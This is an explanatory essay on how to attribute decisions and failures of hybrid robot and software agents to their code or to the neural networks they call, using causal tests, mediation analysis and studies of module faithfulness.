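# Attributing an agent's decisions and failures to its program or to the neural networks it calls

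## Agents whose programs call neural networks

A hybrid agent is a system whose actions come from an explicit program that calls one or more neural networks while it runs. The program is ordinary, readable code that contains the control flow, meaning the branches, loops, thresholds and order of calls. A neural network is a function whose behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to data, and a person cannot predict its output for a new photograph by reading those numbers. To identify what is in front of a camera or close a robot hand around an object, the program passes inputs to a network and continues with the output it receives. The network is the callee, meaning the function being called, and the call boundary is the point where the program hands over the inputs and receives the output.

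Engineers build agents this way because nobody has written rules that can recognize a cup, and because a network would use more computation than ordinary code to divide eight by two and would occasionally get it wrong. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which answers questions about pictures by running Python. Codex, a language model that writes code, receives the question and a list of available functions, with a description of each one's inputs and outputs. It writes a short program for that one question, and a Python interpreter runs it.

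Several of the functions are neural networks. In one example from Surís and colleagues, the question is how many muffins each child in a photo can have for it to be fair. The program calls an object detector to find each "kid" and again to find each "muffin", counts both lists, and divides the 8 muffins by the 2 kids. Another program looks for the drink with no alcohol. It loops over the drinks in the photo, gets a name for each from one network ("gin", "dr pepper"), asks the language model GPT-3 whether that drink has alcohol, and returns the first drink for which the answer is "no". The loop and the comparison with "no" are code, while GPT-3 supplies the fact that gin contains alcohol.

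ViperGPT only produces answers, while *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well twelve language models write the same sort of program to control robot arms. The seven core tasks include lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other, and the information given to the models ranges from perfect knowledge of the scene to raw camera images. In each turn, a model receives observations and writes a Python program, which runs to its end, calling perception and control functions. With one program per trial and only low-level functions to call, none of the twelve models matched the programs written by human experts. More recently, *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.0% success on the same seven tasks for Claude Opus 5 working through a coding tool, compared with 82.6% for the human-written programs in its comparison.

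Some of these programs now call learned motor skills as well as learned vision. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of 60 matched episodes. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 40 by writing code, and on 51 when that code called a learned policy for grasping. The learned policy succeeded on 32 by itself.

Some language models connected to robots are not hybrid agents in this sense, because the model issues a single call, sees the result, and then picks the next one. The transcript records choices already made, as Li and colleagues put it, and no program set in advance when to branch.

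### A household robot in eight lines

Suppose someone tells a household robot to pick up a cup, and the robot runs this:

```python
image = camera.photo()
cups = [c for c in detect(image, "cup") if c.score >= 0.60]
choice = ask_vlm(image, cups, "Which cup is safe to lift?")
if choice is None:
    say("I see no cup that is safe to lift.")
else:
    held = grasp(image, cups[choice].box)
    say("Done." if held else "I could not lift it.")
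```

It is a toy, but each of its three network calls has a close relative in real systems.

`detect` is a detector, a callee that reports what is in an image or scene. It takes the photo and the word "cup" and returns a list with one entry for each object the network classifies as a cup. Each entry holds a box (four pixel coordinates) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The text-prompted function in CaP-X that calls SAM3, a network for outlining objects, has nearly the same inputs and outputs, but each entry also includes the object's outline. The rest of line 2 is code that discards every entry scoring below 0.60.

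Line 3 is a model query, a question the program sends to a language model or, as here, to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The program sends the question along with the photo, on which the surviving boxes are drawn and numbered. The model produces text, and code inside `ask_vlm` converts it to a position in the list, or to `None` if the model answers that no cup is safe or if the list was empty. If the result is `None`, the fallback branch runs, and the robot speaks and leaves everything on the table. Fu and colleagues gave one of their real robots a function like this, with the example question "which of these segmentation masks should I pick?"

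The last of the three, `grasp`, is a controller, or learned skill, meaning a callee that turns a request into a sequence of motor actions. It receives the photo and one box, and returns a single bit to the program, true if the fingers are holding something. Most of what the skill does is several seconds of arm movement, which isn't returned to the program as a value.

A designer could have put that last boundary somewhere else. In CaP-X, the learned part of grasping is a network called Contact-GraspNet, which takes a depth image, the camera's parameters and an outline of the object, and returns candidate hand poses with a score for each. Code then picks a pose, and a conventional solver works out the joint angles. One program in that study skips high-scoring grasps from the side in favor of one from above, and uses the highest-scoring grasp if it finds none from above. At the other extreme,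 Li and colleagues describe a program that calls two learned policies, each of which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. One policy attempts the whole task, a learned check examines the result, and if the attempt failed, the other policy works through the remaining steps. So "the robot grasped the cup" can describe either a single call to an opaque network or a network's proposal followed by a selection made in readable code.

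The threshold and the fallback are also realistic. One program in CaP-X treats a cube as lifted if its calculated average height is above 0.15 meters. Another looks for a brown spill by having a network point at it. If that fails, the program tries the phrase "stain", then "brown liquid", before ending the search.

### The author, the running program and the networks

A language model can write an agent's program, and the program can also call a language model when it runs. These two roles are easy to confuse. Suppose a language model wrote the eight lines on Monday, including the 0.60, the wording of the question and the fallback. When the robot faces two cups on Tuesday, the program's text is fixed and would be the same whatever was on the table. Any influence Monday's model has on Tuesday's choice comes through the code, just as a human programmer's would. It is fair to ask whether the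 model should have written a better line, but that question is about the program's author. Tuesday's decision can be attributed only to the program as it runs and the networks it calls while running.

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest real case. During training, a coding agent writes and revises a folder of Python files, testing them on a simulated robot. On the robot-arm tasks, no language model edits the code after training. The finished program, which still calls neural networks for perception and grasping, succeeded in 490 of 700 trials.

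The program and the neural network are harder to separate when the same model writes the program and is called by it. In CaP-X, the function that answers questions about images sends them to Gemini-3-Pro, which also wrote some of the programs. For those programs, the same weights fill both roles, but with different inputs. The model writes the program from a task and a list of functions, and when the program calls it, it gets a specific image and question.

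In *OpenRUA*, Claude runs a program, inspects the result, and writes another, so it makes decisions during the episode, between programs. Decisions are easier to attribute when each program execution is considered separately. Chu and colleagues describe a program that pulls a drawer in short bursts and stops if the gap between the fingers falls below 8 millimeters. Claude wrote that rule, but the running program applies it to a sensor reading that did not exist when Claude wrote the program.

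### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong output from one part of the agent, while a failure is a task the agent doesn't complete. Suppose the detector labels the sugar bowl as a cup, with a score of 0.70. That is an error, but if the vision-language model then chooses an undamaged, empty mug, the robot still completes the task and probably nobody notices. Code can also produce errors, for instance by passing `cups[choice + 1]` to the grasping skill.

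An agent can also fail without an obvious error by any of its parts. Chu and colleagues assigned a single cause to each of 413 failed episodes. They attributed only 100 (24%) to the agent's mistakes in perception, control or waiting. In 79 others, the benchmark required something that was not in the instruction. In 14 of these, the agent pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 millimeters and stopped, but the benchmark required more than 140.

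Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that errors accumulate as a program runs, and a mistake in the middle of a long task may surface only at the end, several calls later. If three calls are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right in about 86% of runs.

### What depends on the answer

Attributing a failure to the right component helps identify what to repair. *FIT-MAC* (2026) shows two runs in which a robot fails to put a bowl on a plate. In one, the detector finds the candidate bowls, but the vision-language model picks the one next to the ramekin when the instruction specified the one next to the cookie box. The controller then grasps the bowl the model picked, so a better gripper skill would not help. In the other, the model picks the right bowl but the gripper repeatedly fails to grasp it, so a better vision-language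 model would not help.

The same goes for whole systems. The method for synthesizing robot policies in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) fails mostly at grasping. The paper traces this to the method's ready-made grasp module, so improving the rest of the policy would probably have left the main problem in place. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), with 70 real-robot trials per method, the most common failure was matching the instruction to the wrong object. Detection and grasping failures were occasional, so a better detector would have helped little.

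The attribution problem also arises in training. When Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a small code-writing model, they worried that noisy perception would make "otherwise correct programs" fail and that the model would be penalized for perception errors, so they trained it on true object positions from the simulator. Its success rate at lifting a cube in simulation rose from 25% to 80%.

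The answer also determines what to test. An engineer can check the fallback in the eight lines without a camera by feeding in an invented list in which nothing scores above 0.60 and confirming that the robot speaks and stays still. That test can pass even if the vision-language model labels cracked cups as safe. To detect that error, the engineer has to run the model on photographs of cracked cups.

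Someone who reviews the program's eight lines before the robot is switched on can check the threshold, the order of the calls, the wording of the question and the fallback, but not what counts as "safe to lift", which appears nowhere in the code. Gao and colleagues object that perception in programs like these is "trusted, not verified". That is slightly overstated, since the CaP-X program that measures the cube's height does so to check whether its own grasp worked. But the check starts by getting the cube's outline from SAM3, so it relies on a second network output to test the first result.

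### A spilled cup

Counting failures by cause works best when only one part goes wrong at a time. The following run of the household robot is harder to classify.

A counter holds an empty white mug, in front of a white wall, and a glass cup full to the brim with hot tea. The robot picks up the tea, spills it, and reports "Done." The complete log shows that the detector returned both cups, the full one with a score of 0.93 and the empty mug with 0.55. Line 2 of the program then discarded the mug, so the vision-language model received a photo with one numbered box, around the full cup, and chose it. The grasping skill grasped the cup it was given and correctly reported that it was holding something.

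One engineer blames the code. The detector found the mug, and a threshold of 0.50 would have kept it on the list. The vision-language model would then very likely have chosen it over a full cup of tea.

A colleague blames the detector, arguing that the mug was in plain view and should have scored far above 0.55. The colleague defends the 0.60 threshold because it keeps out sugar bowls and vases.

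A third engineer points at the vision-language model. It could see that the only cup on offer was full to the brim, and it was free to answer that none was safe, in which case line 5 would have run and the tea would still be on the counter. (Though "Which cup is safe to lift?" rather presumes that one of them is, and that wording is part of the code.)

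## What it means for the code or the network to have made the decision

Each of the three engineers picks one part of the agent, imagines it working differently, and concludes that the tea would have stayed on the counter. All three conclusions can be true at once. The engineers start to disagree when each adds "so that part made the decision", and to settle this they need to agree on what it means for a part to have made the decision.

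### Two tests and a cup that scores 0.48

Write the robot's action as a = P(x, y). P is the program, x is everything the program reads directly (the photo, the instruction, a bumper switch), and y is what the callee returns. The callee works from inputs that the program hands over, so y itself depends on x. Two tests apply to any single action:

- **Network test:** keep the code and x as they were, and replace y with some other value. Does the action change?
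- **Code test:** keep x and y as they were, and replace P with some other program. Does the action change?

A simpler robot than the one that spilled the tea drives around a house collecting cups, and it stops whenever its detector returns a cup with a score of at least 0.5. It passes a cup on a shelf, the detector scores the cup 0.48, and the robot drives on. The robot would have stopped if the score had been 0.55 or if the threshold had been 0.45, so the answers to the network test and the code test are both yes. "The detector missed the cup" and "the threshold was too high" are both fair descriptions, and more detail in the log won't show that only one of them is right.

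We can say whether the score or the threshold caused the miss once we specify an alternative to compare it with. The score made the difference compared with the 0.9 that a better detector might give a cup in plain view, but not compared with the 0.47 that the same detector returns one video frame later, which is also below the threshold of 0.5. Similarly, if last month's version of the code had a threshold of 0.45, this month's edit made the difference, but choosing 0.5 over 0.6 did not, because the agent would have missed the cup at either threshold.

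A "yes" on the code test means little unless the alternative program is named and is one that somebody might really have used. Without that restriction, the answer is always yes, because someone can always write a program that stops at every shelf. A "no" on the network test, however, can be informative even when y ranges over every possible value. Suppose the program also contains a line that sends the robot back to its charger when the battery falls below 10%. At 8%, no score changes the action, so the detector had no influence on it.

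Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss the same issue using the sentence "Susan's running rather than walking to music class caused her fall." It has two readings. On the first, Susan would not have fallen if she had walked. On the second, walking would also have made her fall, but she actually ran. "A score of 0.48 rather than 0.55 made the robot drive on" is true on the first reading. If we replace 0.55 with 0.30, the sentence is true only on the second, because the robot would also have driven past the shelf with a score of 0.30.

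Halpern and Pearl define causes relative to a model of the situation, and whoever builds the model chooses which facts can vary and which are background. Oxygen is usually background to a forest fire, though someone analyzing fires on Mount Everest might list it as a cause. An engineer who hasn't touched the threshold in a year will probably treat it as background and blame only the detector's score, while a colleague who tunes thresholds all day will identify the threshold as a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this a strength, because it turns the dispute into one about which model better represents the case. That seems right for a robot, since the choice of model depends mostly on what somebody is able and willing to change.

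### Direct and mediated effects

Both tests take x as given. But x can influence the action by two routes, because the program reads it directly and also passes it to the callee. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives definitions that separate the routes. In one of its examples, an applicant's sex might influence an employer's hiring decision directly, or only through the applicant's qualifications, and a discrimination case concerns the direct influence.

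Suppose the detector scores the cup 0.62 in a bright photo of the hallway and 0.48 in a dim one. With the threshold fixed at 0.50, the robot stops in bright light and drives on in dim light. Dimness affects the decision only through the detector, since nothing in the code depends on brightness.

Now an engineer adds a line that lowers the threshold to 0.45 whenever the photo's average brightness is low. There are four ways to pair what the code reads with what the detector returns:

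| | Score from the bright photo (0.62) | Score from the dim photo (0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| Code reads the bright photo (threshold 0.50) | stop | drive on |
| Code reads the dim photo (threshold 0.45) | stop | stop |

In normal operation only the top left and bottom right cells occur. The other two need a deliberate mismatch, with the brightness of one photo and the score from the other. Call the bright photo x₀ and the dim one x₁, write N(x) for the detector's score, and count stopping as 1 and driving on as 0. Pearl's definitions then give:

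- total effect of the dimness: P(x₁, N(x₁)) − P(x₀, N(x₀)) = 1 − 1 = 0
- direct effect: P(x₁, N(x₀)) − P(x₀, N(x₀)) = 1 − 1 = 0
- mediated effect: P(x₀, N(x₁)) − P(x₀, N(x₀)) = 0 − 1 = −1

Dim light affects the detector a good deal, but the new line of code compensates. An engineer who compared only the two ordinary runs would therefore wrongly conclude that dim light doesn't matter.

The direct and mediated effects here don't add up to the total. Pearl proves that the total equals the mediated effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Going from the dim photo back to the bright one, with the score held at 0.48, turns a stop into a drive-on, so the reverse direct effect is −1. The mediated effect is also −1, so the total is −1 − (−1) = 0. In a linear system, Pearl's formula reduces to the sum of the direct and mediated effects. A threshold is highly nonlinear, so we shouldn't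 expect the effects in a hybrid agent to split neatly into a code part and a network part.

Another version of the direct effect, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, fixes the callee's output at a chosen value instead of the value it would naturally have had. With the score fixed at 0.48, switching the code's input from the bright photo to the dim one changes the action from driving on to stopping, but with the score fixed at 0.62, the action stays the same. In Pearl's example, a drug works only alongside aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, but it has a controlled direct effect if someone supplies the aspirin. Anyone who reports a direct effect of an observation on a robot therefore has to report the value at which they held the network's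 output.

In medicine, the natural effects are hard to measure because a researcher would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With software, an engineer can run the detector on both photos and feed the code any pairing, though doing this partway through a real episode takes more care, as a later section explains.

A change to the code can also affect the action either directly or through the model's answer. Rewording "Which cup is safe to lift?" as "Are any of these cups safe to lift, and if so which?" can alter the action only by altering the answer. The code test misses this effect because it holds the answer fixed. To count the wording as part of the code's contribution, the engineer has to send the new question to the model and let the answer, y, change.

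### A backup and a double cause

The two tests are versions of the "but for" test, under which one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The test fails in two situations, both of which come up in ordinary robot code.

One is a backup that would have given the same result. The spill-wiping program from Fu and colleagues' study, described earlier, has such a backup. Molmo, the network that points at the spill, gives SAM3 a location to outline. The program has SAM3 search for a "stain" only if this fails. Suppose Molmo finds the spill and the robot wipes it, but the search for "stain" would have found the same spill. Without Molmo's output, the robot would still have wiped the same patch of table, so the answer to the network test is no.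 Yet Molmo's output guided the wiping, and the search for "stain" never ran.

Philosophers call this preemption, and the stock example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so the bottle breaks with or without Suzy. Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by allowing the but-for test to run under altered circumstances, within limits. In slightly simplified form, their definition has three conditions:

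1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some way of fixing other variables so that the outcome would disappear if the candidate were different. Fixing them must not disturb the process that really produced the outcome. With the candidate left as it was, the outcome has to survive, even if any of the intermediate steps go back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

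In the actual run with the spill, the "stain" search never ran, so it returned no result. If we hold that fixed and remove Molmo's output, there is no outline and the robot wipes nothing, so Molmo's output was a cause.

The same method doesn't make the backup, SAM3's ability to find a "stain", a cause of the wiping. If Molmo is switched off, the wiping does depend on that ability. But condition 2 requires the wiping to still happen when the "stain" search is set back to its actual value, which was no result. With Molmo off and no result from the search, the wiping doesn't happen.

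This works only if the model of the run is detailed enough. With just three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both throws as causes. It counts only Suzy's once they add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. They conclude that the model needs a variable whose value depends on which cause was active. For the robot, that variable is the branch the program took, and a log of only the photo and the wiping motion omits it.

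The other troublesome situation is a double cause, or overdetermination, where two conditions are both present and either would have been enough. Suppose an engineer adds a safety check to the household robot:

```python
too_hot = infrared(cup) > 50
unsafe = ask_vlm(image, cup, "Is this cup unsafe to lift?") == "yes"
if too_hot or unsafe:
    leave(cup)
```

The tea is at 80 degrees, the model's answer is "yes", and the robot leaves the cup alone. It would still do so if the answer were changed to "no", or if the limit were instead raised to 90 degrees. From these two tests, it would seem that neither the answer nor the limit had anything to do with the decision.

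Halpern and Pearl describe an example in which two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. On their definition, each match is a cause because the fire would depend on it if the other match were unlit. Likewise, the temperature reading and the model's answer each caused the robot to leave the cup.

Halpern later changed the definition so that other variables may only be held at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on that version. The verdict on Molmo stays the same, because the argument only required holding the unused search at its actual value, "no result". In the hot tea case, however, neither condition counts as a cause by itself, because the other stays true; only the pair does. The dispute continues. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*,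 Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that both main theories in this tradition violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of those two terms. The disagreement over the tea matters little to an engineer, since both versions imply that the robot would have lifted the cup only if both conditions had been different.

A small change to the code turns the double cause into a cause and a backup. If the engineer puts both checks in the `if` line, as `if infrared(cup) > 50 or ask_vlm(...) == "yes"`, Python evaluates the left side first and skips the right side when the left is true. The robot does the same thing with the hot tea, but it never queries the model, so the temperature check is the only cause.

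Tools for debugging agents tend to use the plain but-for test, even when their designers know this literature. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as an inspiration for its method of scoring the steps of a failed run. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The later steps then run again, or, on three of the four benchmarks, a model predicts how they would turn out. The step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If two wrong steps would each ruin the run on its own, correcting only one still leaves a failure, so both score 0. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. This result doesn't show how many of the other runs had two such errors, because a step also scores 0 when all three proposed corrections are poor.

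### How a decision moves into a callee

In the cup-collecting robot, the detector outputs a number and the code turns it into an action. Many programs leave more of the decision to the network. We can roughly measure how much by keeping the code and x fixed, varying y over all its possible values, and counting the different actions that result.

A program transfers the least choice to a network when it branches on a yes or no answer. In ViperGPT's program for finding the drink without alcohol, GPT-3's answer determines whether the program returns each drink or goes on to the next one. The number of options, two in this case, measures the range of choice but not the stakes, since a single yes or no could also start a kettle.

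A query can also return the choice itself. For example, Fu and colleagues' robot can use the function `query_vlm` to ask which segmentation mask (the set of pixels that belong to one object) to pick. The program has another tool draw the masks on the photo, then sends the marked photo with the question. With six masks on the photo, the answer can send the arm to any of six objects, and the code that follows only looks up the object with the returned number. The code still determines which objects are on the list, how the question is worded, and whether anything overrides the answer, but it contains no reason for preferring one object to another. When the robot reaches for the wrong object, the only code changes that help are a different list, a different question or an added rule.

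Planning can move into a skill in the same way. Fu and colleagues compared programs built from low-level functions with programs built from high-level ones. A low-level program has separate lines for each step of a grasp, from outlining the object to computing the joint angles. In a high-level program, one call to `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")` returns a finished grasp. Average success rose steadily as the functions became more high-level, but the researchers warn that such functions mask failures in low-level reasoning. People wrote these functions by hand around the networks, so a decision made inside one is outside the visible program but not necessarily inside a network.

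In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, the function returned a grasp about 10 centimeters from the robot's base when the cube was about 70 centimeters away. The program used the grasp without checking it. After seeing the result, the language model wrote a new program that discards any grasp within 20 centimeters of the base and aims for the cube's measured position instead. This change moved part of the decision back into the code. Fu and colleagues expect other decisions to move from the code to the network. For tasks like pouring and inserting, they suggest that programs keep the task logic and recovery, and leave the movement to learned policies that work from camera images. The number of possible actions is then practically unlimited, because y is a whole trajectory.

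### A learned weight between rules and a network

Some agents have no moment at which code hands a decision over. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, trained agents for Atari games in which two policies run side by side at every step. (A policy takes in the current situation and gives each possible action a probability.) One policy is a neural network that works from the pixels. The other consists of readable rules, such as going up when the player is on a ladder, and works from a list of the objects on the screen. A blending module then mixes the two:

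π(action) = β · π_neural(action) + (1 − β) · π_rules(action)

Either another neural network or a set of rules determines the weight β, which lies between 0 and 1. In the game Kangaroo, the rules shift weight to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the rule policy when nothing is nearby. The mixture scored more than four times as high in Kangaroo as an earlier agent with only a rule policy, and about 18 times as high as a purely neural one.

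Shindo and colleagues plot β over the course of play, coloring each step by the favored module, and describe the colors as "indicating how much each module is used at each step". It is tempting to read β = 0.9 as "the network made 90% of this decision". Two invented steps show what goes wrong, assuming that the agent takes the most probable action:

| | β | Neural policy (up / right) | Rule policy (up / right) | Blend (up / right) |
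|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favor "up" | 0.9 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.81 / 0.19 |
| They disagree | 0.6 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.35 / 0.65 |

In the first row, the agent goes up, as it would have with either the neural policy or the rules alone. This is the same situation as the hot tea, and it can't be inferred from a β of 0.9. In the second row, the network has the larger weight but almost no preference between the actions, so the rules' strong preference for "right" determines the action. The agent would still have gone right without the network, but it would have gone up without the rules.

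β measures a limit on how much each policy can influence the action. At β = 0.9, no change to the rule policy's output can move any action's probability by more than 0.1. In the first row, that isn't enough to alter the choice, but a sufficiently different output from the network would alter it. β is therefore not a causal share, which would have to reflect what the two policies actually favored at that step.

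During training, Shindo and colleagues also penalize values of β close to 0 or 1 so that the agent keeps using both policies. An intermediate β may therefore partly reflect this penalty rather than either policy's influence.

They mention that β can also act as a hard switch, so that the network alone determines the action when β is above 0.5 and the rules alone determine it otherwise. This makes attribution easier because, even when the two policies agree, the switch's position records which one produced the action, and the other is a backup. The weighted version has no such record because both policies contribute to every probability.

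### How often programs delegate

Counts of delegation in real programs are rare, and the best are in *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's system, a language model writes a Python program for a task, and the system stores the program and reuses it on similar tasks where it can. A running program may defer a step to a language model. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tool use, 251 of 3,541 stored programs (7.1%) did so. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school math problems with changing names and numbers, none of the 4,999 programs did.

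The difference makes sense because arithmetic is easy to write as code, and Qi and colleagues conclude that programs defer a step only when it is hard to write as code. But 7.1% is a share of programs, not of decisions. The GAIA programs made 313 such calls, and 304 of them used a general-purpose function that puts no constraints on the request or the reply, rather than the more specific functions for perception. Such a call might return one date or the answer to the entire question. A count of calls would treat the two alike, though in the second case the program may do little more than print what it received.

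The deferred calls also failed often. Qi and colleagues recorded 2,231 failures, more than half of them timeouts. A failed call returns an empty result, so the action then depends on what the code does with an empty y. Among the GAIA tasks that deferred a step, runs passed 75.4% of the time when the call returned something and 58.5% when it failed. The researchers caution that the failed calls may have involved harder questions.

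The large majority of programs defer nothing to a network, so an error at run time has to be in the code. One such program was supposed to find the second-longest word on a Boggle board. Its opening comment describes the task correctly and explains that setting `LENGTH_RANK` to 1 would find the longest word instead, but a few lines later the program sets it to 1. For the code test, the obvious alternative is to set it to 2.

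## Why readable code can mislead about where decisions are made

Anyone who closely reads the Boggle program, which calls no neural networks, can spot its mistake. Reading the code is less reliable when a program does call networks. The Python interpreter still executes the lines in order, but an agent whose program calls `detect` and then `grasp` is detecting cups and then grasping one only if each function does what its name says. When a function is a neural network, nothing in the code guarantees that.

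The complaint is much older than these agents. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, he wrote, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing if anyone still found it convincing. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples, a program that stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The program looks much less impressive once the second node is renamed G1073.

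The same test works on the household robot from earlier:

```python
a = camera.photo()
b = [c for c in f1(a, "cup") if c.score >= 0.60]
d = f2(a, b, "Which cup is safe to lift?")
if d is None:
    say("I see no cup that is safe to lift.")
else:
    held = f3(a, b[d].box)
    say("Done." if held else "I could not lift it.")
```

Renaming `grasp` to `f3` doesn't change how the robot behaves, and the threshold, the order of the calls and the fallback are as clear as before. But the reader no longer has any reason to think that `f3` lifts the object in the box it receives. The strings "cup" and "Which cup is safe to lift?" are still there, but unlike the function's name, they are inputs to the networks, so changing "cup" to "vase" would probably send the robot after a vase.

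McDermott's HAPPINESS node was empty, but `detect` contains a trained network that probably finds most cups. It therefore makes sense to measure how closely a network's behavior matches its name.

### Checking whether "find" finds

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for the degree to which each module does what its name in the program says. They measured it in neural module networks, older relatives of hybrid agents in which many of the program's steps are themselves small neural networks. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

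`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

`find` should pick out every dog in the image and `filter` should keep only the black ones. If the two counts match, the sentence is true.

The modules learn together, usually from the final answer alone. For example, the training data labels "All the dogs are black" as false for a given image but doesn't mark where the dogs are. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the modules would learn their intended jobs anyway, or had looked at a few examples.

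Subramanian and colleagues used two data sets. In NLVR2, the system sees two images and judges whether a sentence about them is true. In DROP, it answers questions about a passage of text, often by counting or comparing numbers. When they scored the modules, they supplied the correct program, so a badly written program could not lower the scores.

For 536 NLVR2 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have returned. The system starts from 36 candidate boxes per image, proposed by a separate detector, and each module gives every candidate a probability. The researchers counted a candidate as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if its overlap with an expert's box was also more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. They computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the module selects most of the right objects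 and few wrong ones. Some objects had no suitable candidate box, so even a perfect module could average only 0.89.

For 215 DROP questions, annotators marked the stretches of text that each module should have selected. Here a module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is

I = −Σ log(probability the module gives to the marked stretch),

summed over the marked stretches. Lower is better, but the best possible score isn't always 0. With two marked stretches, a module can do no better than put half its probability on each, which gives 2 × log 2, or about 1.4.

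The first NLVR2 model judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.7% for LXMERT, the network it was built on, which used no program. By the usual standard, then, the program had made the system readable with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model's average faithfulness was 0.11, and `find` scored 0.12. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and `count` still returned the correct number, three.

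The scoring counted a box as a mistake even if its overlap with the expert's box was only slightly too small. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalizing these near misses, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.25, which is still far below what a reader of the program would expect from the name `find`.

### How one module takes over another's work

`count` caused some of the trouble. For example, when the first model runs `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` on an image with two black dogs, `count` receives a probability for each box and a list of numbers describing what is in it. It adds up these descriptions, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the result through further trained layers to get a count.

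Suppose that early in training, `find` selects both dogs and a sofa, and `filter` lets all three through. The combined description still contains information about dogs and about the color black, so training can adjust the layers inside `count` until they output 2. `count` has then learned to do some of the selecting that `find` and `filter` were meant to do. Because the answer is now right, no error remains to train `find` to exclude the sofa.

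Subramanian and colleagues then tried a `count` that only adds up the probabilities. It has nothing to train and no access to what is in the boxes. A sofa with a probability of 0.9 now raises the count to 2.9, and training can correct that only by changing `filter` or `find`. Faithfulness rose to 0.28, but accuracy fell to 68.4%, partly because simple addition counts two overlapping boxes on the same dog as two dogs, and counts twenty boxes at 5% each as one dog even when there is none. A third version learned to merge overlapping boxes and ignore improbable ones, using fewer than 300 trained numbers and still without access to the image. It recovered some of the accuracy, with the same faithfulness.

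`find` can also do the work of `filter`, because the language part of the system encodes each word in the context of its sentence. In a sentence about a red car, the encoding of "car" may already include "red". `find[car]` can then return only the red cars, so `filter[red]` removes nothing. One model returned no boxes for `find[llamas]` on an image that contained llamas. The sentence mentioned eating, and the researchers suspect that the module was detecting only llamas that were eating. To prevent this, they hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Separately, they pretrained `find` and `filter` on another data set with labeled boxes.

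| NLVR2 model | Correct answers | Faithfulness, all modules | `find` | `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` sees what is in the boxes | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| `count` only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| `count` merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| … and modules see only their own words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| … and `find` and `filter` trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
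| … and both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The last model is about four times as faithful as the first but 2.5 points less accurate. Its faithfulness is still far below the ceiling of 0.89 and depends heavily on the object. The `find` module averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. The faithfulness of `relocate`, a module that moves from an object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

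On DROP, the researchers studied a module called `extract-answer`, which reads the question and the passage and predicts the answer directly. It is useful for questions that the other modules can't express, but a program may then consist of that single call, which explains nothing. It also harms the other modules, because they get no training on the questions it handles. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) and reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8 out of 100. ViperGPT's programs can call a similar function, which sends a question about the image directly to a model. A later section covers how much of the system's accuracy depends on that function.

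Deleting a step can also shift its work to another module. The program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` looks for the longest touchdown. Without `find-max-num`, only `find[touchdown]` is left, but the correct answer is still the longest touchdown, so training rewards `find` for selecting that touchdown and ignoring the others. In one example, a model trained without the sorting modules missed a 2-yard touchdown run that `find` should have returned. The average scores are less clear evidence of this shift. The model without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, worse than the 6.5 of the model whose modules had extra training on their own outputs. But a model that kept the sorting modules and lacked that extra training scored 11.2, so training on the outputs mattered more than having the full set of modules.

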